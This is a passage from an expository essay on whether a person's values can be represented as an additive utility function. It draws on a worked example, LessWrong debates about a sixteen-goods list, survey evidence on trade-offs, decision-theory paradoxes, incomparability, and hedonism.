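Here each u is a utility function of one quantity, scaled from 0 to 1, and each w is its weight. If the weights add up to 1, the sum applies. Otherwise we also need to find k, which measures how strongly the quantities interact.

The woman meets the condition, because with yes-or-no quantities it requires only that she prefers jokes to no jokes with or without the evening, and the evening to no evening with or without jokes. Putting the best outcome into the formula gives

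1 + k = (1 + 0.1k)(1 + 0.5k)

and so k = 8.

| Outcome | U | 1 + 8U | log(1 + 8U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Jokes only | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.59 |
| Evening only | 0.5 | 5 | 1.61 |
| Both | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |

Taking logarithms of 9 = 1.8 × 5 gives 2.20 = 0.59 + 1.61. The logarithm rises whenever U does, so it ranks the four outcomes in the same order. Her choices without risk can therefore be described by a sum of a jokes term and an evening term, although her utility function isn't such a sum.

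With only four outcomes this adds little, since the plain sum 0.1J + 0.5E also puts them in the right order. It becomes useful when jokes and company come in degrees. If J and E can take any value from 0 to 1, then 1 + 8U = (1 + 0.8J)(1 + 4E), so the logarithm of 1 + 8U is always the sum of a term for jokes and a term for company. The plain sum now gives the wrong order for some pairs. For example, it is 0.225 both for 0.45 of an evening without jokes and for a quarter of an evening with all the jokes, so adding even a minute of company to the first ranks it higher. Her utilities for the two are about 0.225 and 0.325, so she prefers the second.

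However, the logarithm doesn't work for gambles. It gives the both-or-neither gamble and the one-or-the-other gamble the same score, 1.10. It also puts jokes alone 27% of the way from her worst outcome to her best. This implies that she would refuse to swap them for a 20% chance of both, but she would accept any chance above 10%.

This matters for a proposal in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Perhaps we could measure how much a person wants things from her choices among outcomes that are certain, without using lotteries, because when quantities come in fine enough degrees, all the sums that fit her ranking agree except in their zero and unit. But for this woman, one method puts jokes alone at 27% and the other at 10%.

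The disagreement may arise because jokes really are better in company, or because jokes and company each add a fixed amount to her life and she likes to gamble, so she chooses the gamble that gives her both or neither. Winterfeldt and Fischer describe a method that suits the second explanation, in which an analyst first fits a sum to a person's choices without risk and then transforms it to reflect the person's attitude to risk. Her choices fit both explanations perfectly, because we can calculate either scale from the other. To find out which is right, we would have to ask her what it is like to text a joke and get no reply.

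### How well sums fit real preferences

Most of the early experiments used choices that involved no risk. Researchers asked people to judge whole options, such as jobs, and also to rate their separate features. They then compared each person's overall judgments with a sum calculated from that person's feature ratings. Winterfeldt and Fischer report correlations typically in the high 0.80s or low 0.90s, where 1 would be a perfect match.

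They found only two experiments that used gambles. In one, students judged apartments with 14 attributes, and the experimenter directly tested the attributes he doubted were independent. A sum fitted the students' preferences for choices without risk, but their preferences violated additive independence. In the other experiment, on job offers with three attributes, 6 of the 10 people departed from additivity by small but statistically significant amounts. Yet additive utility functions predicted people's judgments well in both experiments. For the job offers, additive functions did about as well as non-additive ones, with average correlations in the mid-0.90s.

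A correlation is a poor test of whether someone's utilities can be written as a sum. The sum that best fits the woman's four utilities gives −0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 where the correct values are 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Its correlation with her utilities is 0.97. Yet the sum scores her two gambles equally, while she values one more than the other by a fifth of the distance from her worst outcome to her best. Winterfeldt and Fischer note that sums approximate most functions well if more of each quantity is always better. A high correlation may therefore show little more than that people prefer more of each quantity.

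When a sum doesn't fit, the weight we measure for one quantity also depends on the others. Jokes are worth 0.1 to the woman on a day without friends and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on an evening with friends. An analyst who asked about only one of these cases would get a definite number and no warning that the other case differs. Winterfeldt and Fischer say that the person answering often objects, because questions about one quantity make no sense to him until he knows about the others.

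Chajewska and Koller were more pessimistic about writing utilities as sums. Earlier researchers had rarely found additive structure in databases of people's utilities. Chajewska and Koller tried a more flexible search on data from 51 women who were deciding whether to have a prenatal test for Down's syndrome. Each of the 22 outcomes consisted of five things: which test the woman had, whether the fetus was affected, whether she lost or ended the pregnancy, what she knew about the fetus, and whether she had a successful pregnancy later.

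The best-fitting models divided the women into three groups whose utility functions had different structures. When the women rated the outcomes on a scale, one group's utility function was fully additive. When they answered questions about gambles, no group's was, and in all three groups the value of a later pregnancy depended on how the present one ended. This is understandable, because losing a pregnancy is a different event for someone who will never have another. The difference between ratings and gambles fits the theory, since additivity is harder to satisfy for gambles. But Chajewska and Koller caution that the sample was too small to show the true structure of anyone's utilities.

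Their models are still sums, but each term can involve two or three quantities, and the same quantity can appear in several terms. For the woman with the jokes, one term might cover jokes and company together, and another might cover sleep. *Decomposed Utility Functions and Graphical Models for Reasoning About Preferences* shows that a form of utility independence obeys the same rules as independence in probability theory. Analysts can therefore draw diagrams of which quantities interact, much as statisticians do for random variables.

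### When independence holds only some of the time

Sometimes two quantities are independent only within a certain range. Suppose the woman's utility for an evening of h hours with j jokes is 2h + j if the evening lasts up to four hours. After that, the jokes become running jokes and everyone enjoys them more the longer the evening goes on, so her utility becomes 2h + jh/4. The two formulas agree at four hours, where both give 8 + j.

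Suppose she can choose between an evening that is sure to last four hours and one that is equally likely to last two or six. If she tells no jokes, she is indifferent, since both options are worth 8. If she tells eight jokes, the four-hour evening is worth 16 and the gamble is worth (12 + 24)/2 = 18, so she prefers the gamble. Hours are therefore not utility independent of jokes over the whole range, but they are independent among evenings shorter than four hours and among longer ones.

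*Patchwork Constructions of Multiattribute Utility Functions* turns this into a method. It divides the possible outcomes into regions, assumes utility independence inside each, and joins the pieces into one function that matches the preferences the person has stated in particular regions. The paper describes the results as robust and highly accurate approximations to other utility functions, though this is the developers' assessment of their own method. The quality of any patchwork must depend on whether its boundaries are in sensible places. Here the boundary is at four hours, and a patchwork that put it at six would get her gamble wrong.

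Using separate regions means asking her more questions, because we can't infer her values for long evenings from her answers about short ones, except where the regions meet. If every outcome had its own region, we would need the table of 1,024 numbers again.

### A joke at someone's expense

In the examples with jokes and evenings, the interaction changes how much a joke is worth but never makes it bad. Now suppose one of the friends, Tom, has a stammer, and the woman imitates it. Everyone else laughs. Does the laughter make up for some of the harm or make it worse?

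She might think the laughter was good but not worth hurting Tom. A sum can describe that view, with 3 points for each laugh and a large penalty for the hurt. But she might instead wish that nobody had laughed, even if Tom would have been just as hurt. Laughter would then make an ordinary evening better but this one worse, which violates preferential independence. Taking logarithms won't help, because a change of scale never changes which of two outcomes she prefers.

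In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore called a whole an "organic unity" if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) gives everyday examples, such as a disgusting dish made of tasty ingredients. It also discusses a view associated with Kant, that it is good when a virtuous person is happy but bad when a vicious person is. On that view, the value of happiness depends on what accompanies it, as the value of the laughter at Tom does.

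If organic unities exist, a common type of argument in ethics is unreliable. In 1975, James Rachels compared two men who each want an innocent cousin to drown. One drowns him. The other finds the cousin already drowning and does nothing. Their conduct seems equally bad, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral weight in itself, and that active euthanasia is therefore no worse than passive euthanasia. According to Brown, Kagan's *The additive fallacy* (1988) objects that arguments like this rely on an unstated assumption that value is additive. A difference that doesn't matter in one pair of cases may still matter a lot in another.

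The mistake is easier to see with jokes. When the woman tells a joke about the weather, it makes no difference whether Tom is in the room, but nobody would conclude from this that his presence makes no difference when she does the impression. Kagan's objection shows only that the drowning cousins can't settle the question of euthanasia by themselves, not that Rachels was wrong about it.

### Choosing better quantities

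In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz defends adding values together by arguing that apparent exceptions disappear once we include everything the person cares about. He likes cycling and he likes music, but he doesn't like them together because he can't concentrate on either. So he also cares about concentration, which the original list left out. Likewise, someone who is glad when the virtuous are happy and sorry when the vicious are happy probably also cares about people getting what they deserve.

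The woman's utility function can be repaired in the same way, by replacing "laughter" with two quantities, pleasure that harms nobody and pleasure in someone's humiliation. Each laugh could add 3 points for the first kind of pleasure or subtract 2 for the second, with a separate penalty for Tom's hurt. The function then always counts more harmless pleasure as better and more pleasure in humiliation as worse.

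*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes a similar point about how to find out what someone basically wants. If she has a basic desire for happiness, more happiness should always be an improvement when everything else she cares about stays the same. If it isn't, the list of basic desires must be wrong. This test is reasonable, but it covers only one quantity at a time, so it can't show that the right list will give a sum. The farm and the apartment pass the test, although no sum fits them. Jokes and evenings also pass, and a sum even fits them for choices without risk, but the woman's utility function still has its interaction term.

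Brown goes further than Schwarz and argues that additivity, properly defined, places almost no constraint on the values of whole outcomes. The definition has to avoid counting anything twice, as the woman might do with jokes and the risk of death. In Brown's framework even "she tells jokes" and "she sees her friends" overlap, because both rule out a day with neither. Adding the values of overlapping parts leads to absurd results. For example, "jokes and jokes" is the same as "jokes", so the value of jokes would have to equal twice itself, which is only possible if it is zero.

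Once the parts don't overlap, a sum is almost always available. Each of the woman's four outcomes rules out the other three. Assign these values:

- ruling out neither: 16/30
- ruling out jokes only: 13/30
- ruling out the evening only: 1/30
- ruling out both: −14/30

Having both rules out the first three, so it is worth (16 + 13 + 1)/30 = 1. Jokes alone are worth (16 + 1 − 14)/30 = 0.1, the evening alone is worth (16 + 13 − 14)/30 = 0.5, and neither is worth (13 + 1 − 14)/30 = 0. The interaction is gone, and the same method would work for any four numbers.

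But these parts are useless to her, because she can't get "not having jokes without company" by itself. Brown accepts this and compares such parts to being red, since nothing can be red without being some particular shade. He concludes that the values of such parts have no practical importance, and that additivity is a significant claim only about parts that can exist on their own, as a pedal can exist without a bicycle. By that standard, "three jokes" is also incomplete, since no day consists of three jokes and nothing else. But the woman set out to use quantities she can count. Once she has chosen them, whether their values add up depends on her preferences, and the values of jokes and evenings don't add up.

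Schwarz acknowledges that his version of additivity is compatible with any values. In the worst case, he says, we can treat the complete outcome as the only thing that has value. He offers additivity as a rule for thinking about values rather than a claim that could turn out false. The rule is good advice, because when values don't add up, someone has often forgotten something. But since the rule fits any values, being able to write a person's values as a sum tells us little about her unless we know what kinds of quantities she allowed herself to use.

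Building the curves for a sum also requires adjusting one quantity until it exactly makes up for a change in another. A commenter on Schwarz's post pointed out that this may not always be possible, because combined quantities may have gaps. If happiness always matters more when people deserve it, the possible values of "happiness together with desert" might fall into two separate bands, and no amount of happiness would match a value in between. The commenter suggested filling the gap with imaginary outcomes, and Schwarz thought the problem might not be serious.

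A more awkward problem is that new quantities may not vary separately from the old ones. Schwarz suggests that someone who wants to be rich and wants to be famous, but doesn't want both, could add "not being both" to his list. The woman could likewise add "jokes told in company" and give it 0.4, making her utility function a sum of three terms. But nobody can change the third quantity while holding the other two fixed, because jokes on an evening with friends are jokes in company. The independence conditions all require holding the rest fixed, so she can no longer test the new term, which only names the interaction between the other two.

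"Pleasure that harms nobody" is better than that, because it describes something people recognisably care about, but it is harder to count. Anyone at the table can count laughs, but to sort them into harmless and cruel she needs to know who minds, how much, and whether hurt feelings count as harm. If Tom laughs along, she has to work out whether he is enjoying himself or hiding that he is hurt. These are most of the moral questions she already had about the joke, and she now has to answer them before she can fill in the quantities, rather than when she sets the weights.

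## Sixteen goods and their rates of exchange: attempts to write out a whole utility function

*240 questions for your utility function*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes to cover everything a person values with sixteen goods. It claims that 120 ratios, one for each pair of goods, would describe a human utility function succinctly and robustly.

The goods come from a list by the philosopher William Frankena, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* calls one of the most comprehensive anyone has suggested. The post reduces its eighteen entries to sixteen by merging truth with knowledge and beauty with aesthetic experience: life, health, pleasure, happiness, knowledge, beauty, virtue, love and friendship, justice, harmony in one's own life, achievement, self-expression, freedom, security, novelty and good reputation.

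Frankena meant these as things that are good in themselves, which doesn't imply that everyone wants them. One commenter pointed out that some people dislike novelty and adventure, and that two people could weight the categories identically but fill them with completely different things. The categories also overlap. A joke told to friends involves friendship, pleasure and self-expression, so a careless player will count it three times.

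To find the ratios, the post suggests a game in which players invent stories that force a choice between two goods. In one story, you are a dissident in hospital, and doctors loyal to the regime add a day to your recovery for every day you spend speaking to your allies. You have to choose how many days a week to speak. In another, an athlete takes a supplement that perfects her body but destroys her ability to express herself, and she must choose a dose between 0 and 100 mg. The storyteller scores a point for the story, and another if the listener is stuck or answers exactly 50:50. Someone playing alone writes two stories for each pair, one that trades the second good for the first and one that does the reverse, which makes 240 questions.

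### Fifteen numbers and 105 checks

Sixteen goods form 16 · 15 / 2 = 120 pairs, but their ratios aren't independent. If health counts twice as much as self-expression, and self-expression three times as much as pleasure, then health must count six times as much as pleasure. A commenter on the post therefore objected that the utility function has only 15 parameters. If we set one good at 1 and ask for the ratio of each of the other fifteen to it, the answers determine the ratios for the remaining 15 · 14 / 2 = 105 pairs.

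Someone replied that ratios ought to multiply for a perfectly rational being, but that humans aren't one. Another commenter answered that utilities are real numbers, so their ratios multiply whatever people are like. Both have a point. A player's 120 answers may well fail to multiply, in which case no sixteen values fit them all. The 105 redundant questions are therefore the best part of the game, because they can show that the model is wrong.

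Suppose a player gives the ratios 2 and 3 above, but says that health counts only four times as much as pleasure. A standard compromise takes, for each good, the geometric mean of its ratios to all the goods, including itself:

- health: (1 · 2 · 4)^(1/3) = 2
- self-expression: (1/2 · 1 · 3)^(1/3) ≈ 1.14
- pleasure: (1/4 · 1/3 · 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.44

The new ratios are about 1.75, 2.62 and 4.58. The first two now multiply to give the third, and each ratio differs from her answer by the same factor of about 1.14. This is a sensible way to remove noise if her answers were rough estimates of settled values, but if she has no settled values, it produces consistent numbers that she never endorsed.

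*Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* (Sempere, 2021) describes a website that similarly turns pairwise answers into values relative to a reference item set at 1. For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022), six researchers in the effective altruism movement each spent an hour or two comparing 15 research documents. Their results varied widely. The same researcher also gave different answers when similar comparisons came in a different form, and Sempere suggests that the researchers may not have had well-developed views about the documents' worth. If so, people are unlikely to find it easier to assign values to friendship and justice.

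We could also keep the whole table of ratios instead of reducing it to one number per item, as *Relative value functions a flexible new format for value* proposes. That preserves the player's answers, including their contradictions. But as a commenter there explained, requiring a single value for each outcome lets us work out preferences between outcomes that nobody has compared directly.

### A rate of exchange needs amounts

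The claim that health counts twice as much as self-expression has a definite meaning only if it specifies an amount of each. *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with fruit. Suppose someone values a pound of grapes twice as much as a pound of watermelon, a watermelon weighs ten pounds, and there are 90 grapes to the pound. One watermelon is then worth five pounds of grapes, or 450 grapes. The same person therefore values grapes twice as much as watermelon by the pound, but watermelon 450 times as much as grapes by the piece.

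We could compare fruits by taking a dollar's worth of each, but friendship has no market price. People often avoid this problem by comparing whole ranges, from the worst level of something to the best, but then the weights depend on the ranges. If two job offers differ by $500 a year in salary and an hour in daily commuting time, most people will probably choose the shorter commute. If the offers differ by $50,000 and five minutes, they will choose the higher salary. Someone who says that salary matters more to her than commuting may be assuming particular ranges without noticing.

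The supplement story also depends on a range. In it, 50 mg takes the athlete halfway to "bodily perfection", but how far away perfection lies is left open. A high dose looks more attractive if perfection means living to 150 in good health than if it means a slightly faster sprint.

The hospital story does state its amounts, but the game records the wrong ratio. Suppose each day of speaking is worth a, and each day of recovery is worth b. Speaking for d days a week gives

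a · d + b · (7 − d)

which is greatest at either seven days or none, unless a and b are equal. A commenter saw the problem and predicted that the answer would almost always be zero or one. So if someone chooses five days of speaking and two of recovery, at least one of the goods must be worth less to her the more of it she has. At the split she chose, a little more speaking must be worth exactly the recovery it costs, or she would have chosen a different split. Her rate of exchange at that point is one to one. The game would write down 5:2.

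To turn 5:2 into weights, we need to know the shape of her utility function. If it is w₁ · log(d) + w₂ · log(7 − d), the weights are 5 to 2. If it uses square roots instead of logarithms, the best split satisfies d/(7 − d) = (w₁/w₂)², and the weights are about 1.6 to 1.

The commenter proposed asking instead how many days in a hospital bed would make one day of self-expression not worth it. This fixes one amount and varies the other until the player can't choose, which is also how we placed Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff. The scoring rule encourages this, since a storyteller earns a point for producing a tie. But the log should then record the two amounts that tied, because a page full of "50:50" would be useless.

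### What 896 people would trade

Benjamin and his fellow economists have made the most serious attempt so far to measure such rates. They distilled a list of over 2,000 aspects of well-being and report results for 126, from "your children's health" to "you being a winner in life". In 2022 they surveyed Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

A respondent first rated her level of three aspects over the past year, from 0 ("lowest level possible") to 100 ("highest level possible"). She then chose between small changes from those levels, such as 4 more points of one aspect or 5 more of another. The size of each change was a random whole number from 1 to 8, and in about half the choices both aspects got worse. If she prefers 2 points of health to 5 points of prestige, a point of health is worth more than 2.5 points of prestige to her, unless she made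 a mistake. A statistical model uses many such choices to estimate the value of one more point of each aspect, allowing for error and for differences between people.

Altogether 3,358 people passed the quality checks and made over a million choices. The main estimates use the 896 who completed enough of the survey to cover all 126 aspects, and who made 574,282 choices between them. Benjamin and colleagues set the average aspect (the geometric mean) at 1. They also had software group the aspects by the wording of their descriptions:

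| Group or single aspect | Value of one point (average aspect = 1) |
|---|---|
| Your children's health (parents only) | about 67 |
| Family health and well-being (group) | 4.17 |
| Love and relationships (group) | 3.60 |
| Financial security (group) | 2.70 |
| How satisfied you are with your life | about 2 |
| Sleep (group) | 1.04 |
| Social justice (group) | 0.24 |
| Social trust (group) | 0.21 |

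Concerns about status came near the bottom. Differences between demographic groups were small, although people within each group differed a lot.

People may have just given respectable answers, so respondents in a follow-up survey judged whether someone would play down wanting each aspect because it might look bad. Those judgments accounted for about 15% of the variation in the estimates, and correcting for them left the order mostly intact (a rank correlation of 0.94). Measuring the aspects in standard deviations instead of points also barely changed the order (0.992). So the ranking seems fairly robust, at least for Americans who do online tasks.

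The size of the ratios is less certain. No single question offered a trade of more than 8 points for 1, so the figure of 67 has to come from combining answers. For instance, children's health might be worth several times as much as another aspect that is itself worth several times the average. This works only if ratios multiply, which the model assumes by giving each person one value per aspect and treating any inconsistency as response error. A point is also one hundredth of whatever range the respondent has in mind. The range for a child's health may extend close to death, while the range for "you feeling generous" extends only to a bad mood, so a point may represent a much larger change in the child's health.

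These are also marginal rates, and what people want more of depends on what they already have. Older respondents valued a point of physical health more highly, probably because they had less of it. The estimates describe the slope of a utility function at the amounts of each good a person currently has. To write out the whole function, we would need the slopes at all other amounts, and any interactions between goods like the one between the jokes and evenings.

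Respondents also rated directly how important each aspect was to them, and these ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of the estimated values. Equal steps on the importance scale therefore correspond to equal multiples of value. If one step up means three times the value, two steps mean nine times. Someone who writes a list by intuition, giving family a 9 and prestige a 3, and uses those numbers as weights may have the order right but the ratio badly wrong.

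### Two people who tried it on themselves

In 2009 a LessWrong member started a thread called *Post Your Utility Function*. He had listed things he wanted and given each a number of points. To check the points, he asked himself whether he would trade X for Y, or Y for X, and very often he would do neither. Increasing the offer to several Ys for one X usually didn't change his answer, so he decided that the two were incomparable. He could compare goods in the same area of life reasonably well. Two months later he concluded that his numbers were "completely wrong".

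He asked whether anyone had done better. One person scored the hours of his day, with a vaguely interesting computer game at 0 and something interesting at 1 to 3. Another said that working out a utility curve for money alone had helped with business and medical decisions. A third tried to write out a whole utility function and ended up with vague terms like "comfort". He called the result laughably self-serving because it showed what he would like his values to be. Someone else compared his utility function to his wave function, which he also couldn't write down but still had.

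That last reply is partly right, because failing to write something down is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. But physicists have other evidence for wave functions, and the evidence for a person's utility function would have to be that her choices fit one.

A 2011 post, *[Altruist Support] How to determine your utility function*, calls the thread shocking because almost nobody in it had any idea what their utility function was. It suggests that people start by considering whole histories of the world and asking which they would regard as good news, without asking what they would actually do. They then consider uncertain outcomes, check their preferences against the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and ask whether they want to act on those preferences.

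The author's own answer is a sum. People's lives, happiness, fun and freedom of choice add to it, as do beauty and "awesomeness". Disease, pain and sadness subtract from it, and human extinction carries a large extra penalty. He gives himself and those close to him more weight than strangers, and more so when his own well-being is low. Because the weights depend on his well-being, the answer isn't really a sum of separate terms. He admits that he gives no numbers and doesn't define his terms.

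One commenter complained that valuing awesomeness means valuing valuable things. Another said he had thought a girlfriend and a large circle of friends were unimportant until he had them and loved both. This is a problem for a method that relies on imagining outcomes, because he would have answered its thought experiments confidently and wrongly.

The post says that a preference system will probably satisfy the axioms "if it's at all sane". Fifty years of experiments suggest otherwise.

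### One trade, several rates

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets like these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

Both bets are worth about $3.95 on average. Many people chose the safer bet but demanded a higher price to sell the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people did this in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Suppose someone values the long shot at $5 and the safer bet at $4, but chooses the safer bet. This violates Transitivity, which implies that she should choose the long shot.

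Economists suspected careless answers. In 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott reran the experiment with real money and with controls for every explanation they could think of, and the reversals persisted. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found them among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The usual explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win, while people choosing between bets pay more attention to the chance of winning. In the trade-off game, the same player may therefore use different weights when stating a ratio than when picking between two options.

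People's choices also depend on how the options are described. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22% took the certain option, although the two options were the same as the first group's. When the Many Labs project repeated the experiment in 2014 with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, the effect was about half as large but still clear.

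The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people interpret "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", which would mean the two descriptions are not equivalent. In his experiments the effect disappeared when the wording specified exact numbers, though other researchers still found it with clarified wording. If Mandel is right, the respondents were more sensible than they seemed, and researchers will find it harder to tell which outcomes people think they are comparing.

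The third kind of evidence concerns Independence. Kahneman and Tversky gave 72 people a version of two choices that the economist Maurice Allais had devised in 1953, with prizes in Israeli pounds:

| | Safer option | Riskier option | Chose the safer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 2,400 for certain | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 82% |
| Second choice | 34% chance of 2,400 | 33% chance of 2,500 | 17% |

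If the utility of winning nothing is 0, preferring the safer option in the first choice means that u(2,400) > 0.33 · u(2,500) + 0.66 · u(2,400), and so 0.34 · u(2,400) > 0.33 · u(2,500). Preferring the riskier option in the second choice means that 0.34 · u(2,400) < 0.33 · u(2,500). Of the 72 people, 61% had both preferences, and no utility function over the prizes fits that combination.

In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 study that included these choices, using 4,098 people in 19 countries. They reproduced most of its results, often with smaller effects. But Pavlo Blavatskyy and colleagues reviewed the experiments on Allais's choices in particular and called the paradox fragile. It tends to appear with large imaginary prizes and when the middle prize is close to the top one, and some designs produce the opposite pattern.

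Preference reversals and framing effects are more damaging to a list of sixteen goods than Allais's finding, because in those cases the rate of exchange between goods depends on how the question is asked. Someone could make Allais's choices and still have steady rates of exchange between health and friendship whenever no risk is involved.

A commenter on *Against utility functions* notes that many intelligent people stand by their choices after seeing that they violate the axioms, and concludes that the axioms are at fault rather than the choices. This is plausible for Allais's choices, since a person may reasonably hate the thought of having given up a guaranteed 2,400. It's much less plausible for the disease problem, since few people who saw the two versions side by side would insist that it should matter whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or as deaths.

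### When neither option is better and they aren't equal

A commenter in the 2009 thread cited the finding that a loss hurts about twice as much as an equal gain pleases, and suggested that the man who wouldn't swap X for Y or Y for X might just have disliked losing things. If X and Y are both worth 5, either trade feels like losing 10 to gain 5, so he refuses both. But he should then accept three Ys for one X, unless extra Ys are worth much less than the first. He usually refused those offers too, so he may have been right that the goods were incomparable.

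The philosopher Ruth Chang has developed a test that doesn't involve giving anything up. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and neither tastes better to you. If they were equally good, a slightly more fragrant tea, which you prefer to the first, would also taste better than the coffee. Many people would say that it doesn't. In that case the original tea was neither better than the coffee, nor worse, nor equally good. This is the small-improvement argument, and if it succeeds, Completeness fails. No single number for each drink can represent such preferences, because if u(tea) = u(coffee), anything above u(tea) is also above u(coffee).

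Chang thinks the drinks are still comparable, but stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". To argue for this, she imagines a terrible sculptor, plainly worse than Mozart, who improves in tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. It would be odd if one tiny step turned two comparable artists into incomparable ones, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, even though neither is better and they aren't equal. The weak point is that tiny steps can add up, and the same reasoning would show that nobody ever goes bald by losing one hair at a time.

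That suggests a simpler explanation, which John Broome has defended, that "better than" is vague in the way "bald" is. Suppose a unit of fragrance is worth between 0.8 and 1.2 units of strength to you, and no fact about you fixes the rate more precisely. The coffee has 10 units of strength, and the teas have only fragrance.

| Drink | Value if fragrance counts 0.8 | Value if fragrance counts 1.2 |
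|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 10 | 10 |
| Tea, 10 units of fragrance | 8 | 12 |
| Tea, 10.5 units | 8.4 | 12.6 |
| Tea, 13 units | 10.4 | 15.6 |

The second tea is better than the first at every allowed rate, but neither is definitely better or worse than the coffee. The third tea is definitely better than the coffee. This reproduces Chang's pattern without a fourth relation, because at each exact rate, one of any two drinks is better or the two are equal.

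According to another reply, one drink is better and you just don't know which, so a small improvement to one leaves you as unsure as before. Chang answers that you can hardly be ignorant about which of two drinks tastes better to you. That is convincing for tea but not for careers, because people can be wrong about what is better for them, as the man who had written off friendship was. But if you think the tea is as likely to be better by some amount as worse by the same amount, a small bonus on the tea should make you choose it, even though you still can't say which is better. People who still have no preference after the bonus aren't behaving as if they were merely uncertain.

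The vagueness reply is the most useful one for someone writing down her values. She can replace each rate of exchange with a range and prefer one option to another only if it wins at every rate in the range. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists interval-valued utilities of this kind among the ways to model incomplete preferences. She then needs a rule to avoid trading the better tea for the coffee and the coffee for the worse tea, since her preferences permit each swap. Refusing anything she definitely ranks below something she has already given up is enough. Her preferences will no longer decide every case, and if the sixteen ranges are wide, they will leave most of life's hard choices undecided.

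### Whether the vocabulary helps

*Against utility functions* proposes that people stop talking about utility functions when they discuss ethics for humans. Its concern is with people who think they know their utility function and then draw bizarre conclusions from it or, worse, act on them. In the comments, its author adds that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem ignores the limits of actual thought, since nobody knows probabilities and utilities exactly or makes one plan for their whole life.

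A defender replied that we can always redescribe a series of decisions as one choice of a complete plan. That is correct, but the number of plans grows quickly. Suppose you will receive three yes-or-no pieces of news, one after another, and have to choose between two actions after each. A complete plan must cover 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 situations, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 plans to compare. The defender conceded that the equivalence is mathematical and that computing it may take a huge amount of work.

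The commenters also disagreed about what would count as inconsistency in an ordinary life. One described a man who wants a relationship whenever he is single and wants to be single whenever he is in a relationship. He may be going in circles, like the trader who pays to get back what he started with. A second commenter thought he looks inconsistent, because he won't end up happy with his past choices, but suggested that he always wants both intimacy and freedom and notices only the one he is missing. If so, he has a steady rate of exchange but misjudges it, and writing down both goods might help him. Someone else asked how to tell him from a man who truly wants relationships only some of the time, just as people alternate between sleeping and waking. The reply was to talk to him, since a man of that kind could comfortably say that he prefers to switch.

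*Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* makes a different complaint, that the model doesn't describe how people deliberate. It recommends looking at decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. In that theory, a person's attention moves between possible results, and each one she considers shifts her preference towards an option. She acts when her preference for one option passes a threshold.

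In the post's example, option A gives 200 if one event happens and −200 if a second happens, while option B gives −500 and 500. Each time she thinks about the first event, she moves 700 towards A, and each time she thinks about the second, she moves 700 towards B. Suppose the first event has a 60% chance and she thinks about it 60% of the time. A is then better on average, at 40 against −100 for B. If she acts after a net shift of 700, she chooses A 60% of the time. At a threshold of 1,400 she chooses it 69% of the time, and at 2,800 about 84%.

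So a person with perfectly fixed payoffs can choose erratically, and deliberating for longer makes her more consistent. This describes hesitation better than anything in the sixteen goods, but it still relies on utilities, the 200s and 500s. The post's author acknowledges that the theory holds them constant and thinks this is also false of people. Commenters defended the simpler model, arguing that economists predict a good deal with it, for instance that people buy less of something when its price rises. The author agreed that it can be useful if one remembers what it leaves out.

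Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more fundamentally that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a utility function records the result of someone's thinking but omits the thinking. A person who gives up a friendship for a job at a rate of 3:2 has reasons, and someone who wanted to change her mind would have to address them.

On the other side, a participant in the 2009 thread asked how you could help someone who has no utility function. A good reply was that you mostly need to know he would welcome an option you could offer, which requires much less information than a number for every outcome. For example, a nurse can bring a patient water without knowing how he ranks justice and beauty.

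The vocabulary seems to help most with small, definite trades. It makes people state amounts, and it exposes contradictions such as the ratios of 2, 3 and 4. It does harm when people trust the list over their own reactions to what it recommends. The man who gave points to his wishes in 2009 could tell after two months that the points were wrong, and he can't have learned that from the points themselves. If he had resolved to follow them anyway, he would have had no way to correct them.

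## Happiness as the only quantity: how short a description of values can be

Hedonists hold that how well a person's life goes depends only on her pleasure and pain. Their list of goods has happiness as its only entry, so it needs no rates of exchange, while a list of sixteen goods needs at least fifteen. As *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains, on this view friendship, a degree or a lottery win is good for her precisely because it increases her pleasure or reduces her pain. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *The Experience Machine*, called pleasure "the only good".

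This is a claim about what is good for people. A utility function describes what someone wants, so psychological hedonism, the claim that people want everything else only as a means to happiness, is more relevant here. You can accept either claim without the other.

### Where the reasons stop

The best argument for psychological hedonism comes from David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say he wants to stay healthy. If you ask why he wants to be healthy, he will say sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. A hedonist expects every series of questions like this to end with pleasure or pain.

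Hedonism would also simplify the values of the woman who tells jokes. No sum of a jokes term and an evening term fits her preferences. But if her utilities measure how happy each outcome makes her, her utility function has only one quantity, so it has no interactions. Jokes still work better in company, but this is now a fact about what makes her happy, and a description of her values can leave it out.

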